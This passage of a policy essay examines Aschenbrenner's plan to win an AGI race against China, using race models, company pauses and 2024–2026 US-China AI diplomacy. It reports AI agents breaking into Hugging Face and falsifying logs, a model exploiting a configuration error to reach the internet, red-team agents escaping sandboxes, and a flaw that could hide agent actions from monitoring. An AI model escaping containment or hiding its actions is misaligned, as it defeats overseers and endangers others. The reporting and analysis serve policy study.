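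Branwen suggests four possibilities. America could hack Chinese AI programs on a massive scale, stopping short of nuclear war. It could lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license its AGI to buy China off. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent before the Chinese systems arrived. Branwen rejects "ask the AGIs" as a fifth answer, because the plans the AGIs could carry out might all be ones the government was already unwilling to try. He expects governments to choose some easier stopgap. The mathematician John von Neumann's plan for keeping the American nuclear monopoly was to bomb Moscow at once, which Branwen says might have worked in theory but was never going to happen.

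Aschenbrenner combines several of these options. He would offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits, backed by American military power. He also gives a reason to think that doing nothing would be less foolish than it sounds. In Situational Awareness, he expects the leader's advantage to become permanent at some point, so a rival that arrived a year later would still be far behind. That might save the United States from defeat. But China would still have a system as capable as the American one had been a year earlier, which might be enough to design a pathogen or escape control. To prevent that, the United States needs China to stop developing such systems.

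### Paying China to stop

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), uses a mathematical model to study when the leader in a race can persuade a laggard country to stay out. Simple payments tend to fail. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the payments come in installments, the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal.

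Sharing technology can work better. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same and the laggard could still resume the race if the sharing stopped. In some cases this works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the two sides make a deal only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader does.

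This is awkward for a plan that waits until China has no hope of winning. But Stafford and Trager also find that under some conditions the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is, because accidents in the trailing country's research would hurt both countries. If American leaders feared a Chinese accident enough, they would have a lasting reason to offer China something in return for restraint.

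### If China refuses

Using force would be much harder. The United States would have to find and disable the Chinese data centers that mattered, including any secret ones, before China finished its own superintelligence. China's engineers would still know how to build more, so the Americans would have to keep watching and perhaps attack again. They would also have to avoid a nuclear war.

The United States could use hacking and sabotage to try to keep the attack small enough that China would not retaliate. This would depend on China's restraint, and each attack might gain only months. Otherwise, the United States would have to disarm China first. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible "without taking significant casualties". That standard is very high because China has several hundred nuclear warheads, and an attack that destroyed 99 percent of them would still leave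 several that could each destroy a city. The president would also have to rely on new weapons that had never been used in a war.

A two-year American lead could also leave little room for error in enforcing the deal. Aschenbrenner is confident that a decisive advantage could be built within two years, and he thinks it could come sooner. If it took the full two years, a China that had refused the deal would be building its first superintelligence just as the United States became sure it could disarm China, though the American systems would be far better by then.

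The threat of force might be enough, as Aschenbrenner seems to hope, but only if Beijing believed a president would carry it out. Branwen asks advocates of racing who the "you" in their plans is, and why they are sure this person will follow the plan. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, superintelligence arrives by 2030, so the decision would belong to whoever becomes president in January 2029.

### Spending the lead on safety

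Aschenbrenner would also "cash in" part of the lead on safety. With a two-year lead, a country could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put it four months behind. At the average Chinese lag of about seven months, the pause would leave the United States one month ahead.

The United States could also move computing power from improving AI to making it safe. At tenfold growth a year, giving up half of its supply sets a developer back about three and a half months, and giving up nine-tenths sets it back a year. At first, this seems to use up less of the lead than stopping would. Once AI systems do most of the research, though, having less computing power slows progress every month, so the delay keeps growing.

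These calculations assume that China keeps moving at full speed while America slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, comparing Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save effort. They learn from American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and use American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

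The Project would change this calculation by keeping its work secret. If secrecy succeeded, the lead might grow to 13 or 14 months, but China would then depend less on American progress, so an American pause would slow it less. A six-month pause would shorten the lead by nearly six months, to about what it is today.

### How rivalry affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a lead affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

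A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth. It accepts defeat as long as

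s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e. Any more caution would tempt the second team to gamble. The table gives the risk of disaster for four leads and two levels of enmity.

| Lead (Δ) | Risk when e = 0.8 | Risk when e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead is safer than a small one. The risk falls steadily as the lead grows, until the leader can choose complete safety. But halving enmity, meaning how much worse it is for a country if its rival succeeds, reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. A believable promise to share the benefits would reduce enmity, so the model gives Washington a reason to make its offer early, while there is still risk to reduce. The model's units are abstract, however, so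 it can't show how many months of lead a country needs.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest capability a team could have. With two teams and μ equal to e, the risk is 50 percent when the teams know neither capability and averages 67 percent when they know both, because they sometimes discover that they are nearly level. Adding teams raises the risk in both cases, which is an argument for merging American laboratories. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors similarly showed that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

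#### When luck matters

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If one country's performance exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With d at 0.2, the better performer wins 73 percent of the time when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20.

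Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because countries gain more by cutting corners. They also find that countries are generally safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide the race, so he may be describing that exception. Even then, a clearly visible two-year lead would make the race less dangerous. Visibility would add to the danger if it showed the two governments that they were almost level.

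#### When the laggard gambles

A bigger lead may also make the other side more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, models a race in which either country can deploy a technology before it understands the risks. A laggard with little chance of winning gives up. But a capable laggard that strongly fears defeat may cut corners because it has no other way to win. The paper compares it to a runner who is close enough to win by cheating, but not by running. In that case, the risk to both countries falls if the laggard catches up. An experiment with human participants, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), reached a similar result.

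A larger American lead should make the American project safer, but it could make the Chinese project more dangerous until China is too far behind to try to catch up. China is a capable country, and under Aschenbrenner's plan it would have a lot to fear from losing. If China were two years behind, it might give up or take more risks, depending on how much it thought it could gain by gambling.

#### How long a pause would take

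*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI, which can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than AI can at full speed. Whenever the best system is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ruins both companies. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

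The developers race when the risk is low. When it is high enough, the leader can do best by moving a certain distance ahead of safety research and then waiting until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the leading system is D months of full-speed progress ahead, safety research needs D/g months to catch up, where g is its speed as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. If D is six months and g is one half, the leader must wait a year, and a rival working at full speed would gain a year on it. If g is one quarter, the wait would use up the whole of a two-year lead. The six-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example is enough only if safety research is already nearly keeping up.

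Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their latest systems, because a developer that cheats can make more progress before its rival responds. The Project's secrecy would therefore make restraint harder, although it would protect the lead from spies.

### Safety or bargaining power

Each month the United States spends on safety also shortens the lead that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate. If it starts two years ahead and stops for six months, it has 18 months left to bargain with. If a decisive advantage takes two years to build, it has no time to stop. If one year is enough, it can spend up to a year on safety, but it has to know in advance that a year is enough.

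A pause would also give Chinese leaders more reason to keep racing, because they would see the gap shrink just when the United States needed them to conclude that they had lost. The American officials preparing the offer to China would therefore have a reason to oppose a pause. This would be less of a problem if China agreed to pause at the same time, but then the two governments would be cooperating before the United States had won.

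Other developers could also use a pause to catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs could have competed with the leading American companies. But how long the United States could pause depends on its lead over the nearest developer who would not stop, which may not be the Chinese government.

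### Have leading laboratories slowed down?

Several leading laboratories paused in 2026. OpenAI stopped some training of its most powerful models for two weeks in August, after its systems broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It continued smaller training runs and tests, kept its largest planned run on hold, and tightened its monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models used, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. At tenfold annual growth, a developer that had to take this computing power from a fixed supply would fall about a month behind.

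In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October, so even a short pause can be useful when a developer knows what to look for. Outside checks were weaker. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but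 they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's delay is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research continued, which Amodei said would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also moved sensitive models to isolated computers to make them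 harder to steal, so it used part of the pause to protect its lead.

These pauses suggest that a company can slow down without a government merger, despite Aschenbrenner's worry that a company acting alone would lose ground. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures, and none of the pauses was close to six months long. Anthropic's planned six-week pause would use about a fifth of a seven-month lead. The companies could also expect to start again soon. None of them had to decide whether to stop during an intelligence explosion, while intelligence agencies were claiming that China was about to catch up.

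### Could anyone control a system that advanced so fast?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions that would make an American advantage decisive would also make a superintelligence harder to control. To provide such an advantage, it would have to be superior to every other advanced AI system at the time, as well as to existing armed forces. They think this would probably require very rapid progress. Control methods that worked on one system might then fail on a much more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to develop new ones. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped control.

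They take no position on how likely this is. Aschenbrenner accepts most of the danger, and wants a lead so that developers can stop partway through. His answer is reasonable if developers can tell when to stop and the government's lead is large enough to let them. It works better for the slower route to victory, in which two years of research and factory building produce the advantage, than for his suggestion that a few months could be enough. On the fast route, the system might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in the time a safety team needs to interpret one set of tests.

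### Who would hold the power at home?

Even if the system obeyed its operators, a few people in a company or the government would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make a coup much more likely to succeed, and that democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people. A race would make this worse because they would build the system quickly and in secret, without public input.

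Aschenbrenner replies by pointing to the constitutional checks that already restrain the armed forces. He hopes Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the Constitution. He says he defends democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that lets people with very different values flourish and correct mistakes.

This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive. It is less convincing as a defense of the government project, because the constitutional checks depend partly on people being able to refuse orders. A president who orders soldiers to arrest the opposition needs many of them to obey. The robot police that Aschenbrenner fears in a Chinese dictatorship would remove this protection, and American robots could be just as obedient.

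Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles even when its operators ordered it not to. They doubt that a race would leave time to work out how to do this. Engineers would have to make the system refuse illegal orders without making it refuse to be shut down. There would also have to be a rule for who decides what is illegal when the president and the courts disagree.

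## What have Washington and Beijing agreed without a decisive American lead?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty on AI safety "fanciful" and expects China to negotiate only when it knows it has lost. Diplomacy since 2024 is a partial test of that prediction. By most measures the American lead has been months, far from decisive, yet the two governments have talked about AI several times and agreed on a few things.

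### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping authorized official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, about three weeks before Aschenbrenner published his essays. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the discussion to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

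Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap." He also thought they found the talk of losing control abstract, because China was more interested in using AI across its economy than in reaching AGI. Aschenbrenner's plan would probably make them more interested in superintelligence, since China has to understand it before it can know that it has lost, but the plan would not make them less suspicious of American proposals.

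Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed in Lima, Peru, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. That would be a broader promise, because a government could use AI to detect incoming missiles and still leave the launch decision to its president.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told NPR that the agreement was possible only because of "years of quiet dialogue" in Track Two, the unofficial meetings where scholars and former officials from both countries exchange ideas. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, which carries the NPR report, gives a second example, the military talks that stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, a White House official at the time, used Track Two meetings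 to float ideas for restarting them, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. The two presidents agreed at Woodside to resume the talks.

If one sentence about nuclear weapons took years to prepare, experts would need to start work on the offer to China long before anyone had won the race to superintelligence, because Aschenbrenner's timetable is short.

### The alarm over Mythos

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it." Their attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said the White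 House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to open a conversation, but had not decided what the channel would look like.

During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking." He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) also reports that he said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead." Bessent doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead of the United States.

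The purpose Bessent named is also part of the nonproliferation regime that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to impose after it wins the race. Bessent proposed working on a version of that regime with China while the race continued, much as American and Soviet diplomats drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI. He said they saw the race as "winner-takes-all" and believed the United States had to speed up to win it. Aschenbrenner makes the same case for racing, so his argument can reduce support for negotiation even among people who have never considered whether a treaty would hold.

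### A channel for incidents

Over the summer, AI systems caused several security incidents. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their actions. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the American international broadcaster, cited both as examples of the danger Washington and Beijing now had to discuss.

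On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The two sides agreed to start a dialogue about common goals and threats. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion. Export controls had overwhelmed the talks in Geneva. The negotiators had now found a way to discuss AI even though the dispute over chips was no closer to a solution.

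Xi then spent three days in Washington. On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, but continued to call the technology artificial intelligence.

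The Americans named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The governments had agreed to discuss AI, but not necessarily superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement also gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers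 in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A working channel could matter a lot before the US makes the offer Aschenbrenner proposes. If an American agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese data center, Beijing might take it for deliberate sabotage. A prompt warning would give Chinese officials a reason to wait before retaliating, if they believed it. But they would also learn something from the warning about what the agent could do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The country with the more advanced systems has more of this information to protect.

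Neither government was willing to slow down. Chinese officials had already dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". On the day of the announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year to a year and a half and added that some people said two years, though most published measures suggest seven or eight months. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as concluding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

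### Shenzhen

In a speech at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner on 10 November, Bessent said the administration expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They would also set up the direct channel for alerts that they had agreed on in September. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the text of the speech, which the Treasury released. Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to the prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said both countries "stand to gain from cooperation and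 lose from confrontation", according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026).

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centers, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

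Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi's published words were more general. He called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and ensure that AI "always remains under human control," according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not issued its own summary when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* described the meeting soon afterward. The military pledge should therefore count for less than a signed agreement, at least until Beijing confirms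 it in similar terms.

Even Bessent's version is loose. He said once that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and another time that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chose its own targets would break the first version but might be allowed under the second. An officer who spent five seconds approving an AI's plan of attack would also count as involved. The pledge also doesn't stop either country from developing autonomous weapons. In September the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

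Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026), says he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He did not describe the regulations. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of the Super Intelligence Dialogue they had planned for November.

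In a statement from Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," which fits awkwardly with Aschenbrenner's plan. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to build a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase near the top of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit. In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. The leaders used the phrase much more loosely, to cover trade and diplomacy as well, so it commits them to little. But a lead that let the United States disable China's deterrent would end strategic stability in the usual sense, and Chinese diplomats could point out that an American president had agreed to strategic stability.

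### Did the lead make the talks possible?

Bessent's explanation partly supports Aschenbrenner. The American government felt secure in its lead and was willing to talk. If China had been ahead, officials in Washington might well have feared that any agreement would lock in their disadvantage. But the lead Bessent had in mind was nowhere near decisive, so his account supports negotiating from a modest advantage and gives no reason to wait for a larger one.

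The American lead also doesn't explain the timing. The United States was ahead in 2024, when its diplomats got little from the Geneva talks, and in 2025, when the Trump administration showed little interest in talking. The new factor in the spring of 2026 was a model that frightened officials in both countries. The incidents of that summer then gave them something concrete to discuss.

But Mythos was an American model, so it showed China the size of the American lead as well as the danger. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by it "to the point of despair." Some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up. Aschenbrenner expects this kind of despair to bring China to negotiate, but we cannot separate its effect from that of shared alarm in the events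 of 2026. Shanahan heard some of both in his Track Two meetings, where Chinese participants acknowledged that their country was behind in some areas and said AI was too important not to discuss.

If despair did help, the two sides still agreed on little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He said the September results might be close to the most that the current relationship allows, according to VOA. Remler was describing technologists, who know how short of computing power they are, and McGuire was describing the country as a competitor, so both may be right. Chinese models had also narrowed the gap again by September, so Beijing had more reason for hope when it agreed to the channel than it had in May.

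McGuire's view can support waiting for a larger lead, because if China had no hope of catching up, it might accept terms that it refuses now. But the risk of sabotage would grow as that hope faded. His view can equally support keeping today's aims modest, and his remarks do not establish which is better.

Being ahead also has a disadvantage in negotiations. The Los Angeles Times notes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and uses this to win concessions, as some Americans now think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. China could also argue that the United States should be the one to stop because American companies are the ones racing toward AGI. After Shenzhen, Chinese commentators similarly argued that three-way nuclear arms negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A larger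 American lead in AI would make it easier for Beijing to refuse equal limits on the same grounds.

Trump's own reasoning is harder to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs a president who treats a long lead as the right moment to offer China a share of the benefits. Trump believed the United States might be two years ahead, which is Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy lead, and saw this as a reason to share less. He was talking about the technology itself, and he might feel differently about sharing medicines once the race was over. But after Shenzhen he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the article, concluded that the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

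### What a cheat would gain

Aschenbrenner's case against an early treaty depends on how much a country could gain by breaking it. A country would gain much less by breaking the promises Washington and Beijing have made so far than by breaking a ban on superintelligence.

| Promise | What it asks | What a government could gain by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use (November 2024) | Keep a person in charge of the decision | Little, except perhaps a more automatic threat of retaliation |
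| Alerts about serious AI incidents (September 2026) | Tell a rival about dangerous failures | Secrecy about its systems and their weaknesses |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected in November 2026) | Share some knowledge about safety | A small advantage in know-how |
| Humans involved in major military operations (November 2026, by Bessent's account) | Keep a person in the chain of command | Speed in battle, which could matter a lot in a war |
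| A limit on developing superintelligence (no agreement) | Slow down or stop | On Aschenbrenner's premises, a decisive advantage |

The nuclear promise is easy to keep without inspectors or an American lead, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. The military pledge would be harder to keep, since a commander who was losing to faster machines would want to remove the human from the decision. But none of these promises gives either side a reason to start a secret crash program, so Aschenbrenner could accept all of them and still think that a treaty on superintelligence would collapse. They also fit his account of why nuclear arms control could last.

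These agreements count against any reading of the plan in which the United States has nothing useful to negotiate until it has won. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and a government following Aschenbrenner's sequence could make similar agreements while it raced. It would have good reason to do so, because the plan includes no other diplomatic protection for the years before the offer to China.

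Aschenbrenner predicts that a treaty on superintelligence would break down because the parties would be tempted to cheat. This remains untested because no such treaty has been made. American technology leaders had publicly called for a slower pace, but both governments rejected the idea before either proposed it to the other. This suggests that neither would sign such a treaty now, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's pessimism.

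## What other orders of lead and deal have been proposed?

Aschenbrenner's plan is one of several for combining an American lead with an agreement. The others differ from his on when China gets an offer, what each side gives, what enforces the deal and how it could fail. Most also reject a claim that his case for putting the lead first depends on.

### A coalition that grows

Four months after Situational Awareness came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, an exchange Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. He hoped that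 the coalition's worst adversaries would become so isolated that they would do better to take the same bargain and stop competing.

Amodei keeps Aschenbrenner's order and disputes none of his reasons for it, but the entente would require more of China. Aschenbrenner would promise Beijing noninterference, whereas Amodei wanted countries to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. The Chinese Communist Party could hardly do that without endangering its own rule. The entente would also win over other countries one at a time, so Beijing would have years to organize its own bloc. Chinese companies already let anyone download many of their models, which gives undecided countries an alternative.

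Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He predicted that if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". He thus rejects the premise that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to use it. He wants each government to set binding safety standards for its own companies that allow useful AI tools and rule out systems nobody can control. Each would act for its own protection, and the two could then press other countries to follow.

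If Tegmark is right about control, the two governments barely need to trust each other. Winning the race would be a disaster for the winner, so holding back would be at least as good as building, whatever the rival did. But this argument works only if both governments think disaster is nearly certain. A government that saw a 10 percent risk of losing control, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, could still decide to build. Progress in safety research could also weaken the ban, because each government might come to believe it could control a superintelligence.

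Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a milder coalition in his July 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*. Its members would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing the benefits widely, and stopping countries outside the agreement from undercutting it. They would enforce the agreement mainly by denying chips and cloud computing to countries that broke the rules, much as controls on enriched uranium support nuclear nonproliferation.

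O'Keefe's scheme does not require a decisive military advantage. The United States and its allies already control most of the supply of advanced chips, so they could make the offer now. The leader would also accept rules for its own companies from the start. Aschenbrenner does not ask this of the leader until China has lost. The weakness of O'Keefe's scheme is that the leverage lasts only until China can make enough good chips itself. China is still far from doing so, but a threat to withhold chips gives it a reason to hurry.

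### Competing and talking at the same time

Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, thinks that reaching AGI first would settle very little. If China arrived second with an AI that could only occasionally disrupt American nuclear command, that would still be an intolerable danger to the United States, even if American AI could do the same to China more reliably. The United States would therefore have to keep China from ever gaining certain abilities and confirm that it had stopped trying, which Adler calls "contain and verify". He adds that China has the same interest in containing the United States.

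This undermines the idea that winning the race would end the competition. It also weakens one argument for waiting, because inspectors would need ways to confirm that a country is not building AGI whether the agreement came before or after the race. Adler says researchers have done very little work on such methods. If researchers developed them, the two countries could use them to avoid the race altogether.

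Aschenbrenner could answer that a country with a decisive advantage can tolerate weaker inspections, since it could destroy any secret project it found. That is true, but the country would still have to find the project, so even a government determined to win has good reason to fund research on verification now.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) recommend bargaining with China immediately. They want the United States to keep competing while the two governments agree on guardrails against catastrophes such as engineered pathogens and loss of control. Their precedent is the Cold War, when the superpowers competed to sell nuclear power stations but also signed arms-control agreements and set up hotlines.

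They reject the premise that the United States could be the only country with very advanced AI. They argue that China has enough skilled engineers and that Washington can delay China's access to computing power but cannot prevent it. They also point out that a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold, so the leader cannot count on its lead growing indefinitely.

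Diminishing returns support Brundage and Werner's argument less than the two suggest. On the estimate used earlier, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would stay about eight months behind, even if each tenfold increase in computing power achieved less than the last. Their claim that China will eventually develop very advanced AI does not rebut the view that two years would be enough to win. They also name Amodei as an advocate of a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI, but the entente he proposed was meant to gain an advantage that might be "just a temporary one".

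Their argument about reassurance is stronger. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the party's survival, they might invade Taiwan sooner, cut corners on safety or combine their laboratories behind a national champion. Brundage and Werner think China could then build a data center of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States. They want Washington to tell Beijing now that it does not mean to destabilize the party's authority. Aschenbrenner saves much the same promise of noninterference for the end of his plan, when China would have less reason to believe it.

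Brundage and Werner would make the promise more convincing with actions that help everyone, such as fixing security flaws in widely used open-source software. For verification, they suggest tracking computing power and learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the size of each other's nuclear tests.

They also expected President Trump's taste for deals to create an opening with Beijing. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is roughly the kind of agreement they had in mind. But they propose no limit on superintelligence, so if an intelligence explosion began, the two countries could have a working hotline and joint testing standards without any agreement on the most important issue.

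### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei has moved somewhat away from the entente since 2024. In January 2026 he was still very worried about China, writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In May, Anthropic called a lead over the Chinese Communist Party a "fundamental prerequisite" for favorable terms with authoritarian states. It supported talks with Chinese safety experts but thought the talks would go best when the United States had a large advantage.

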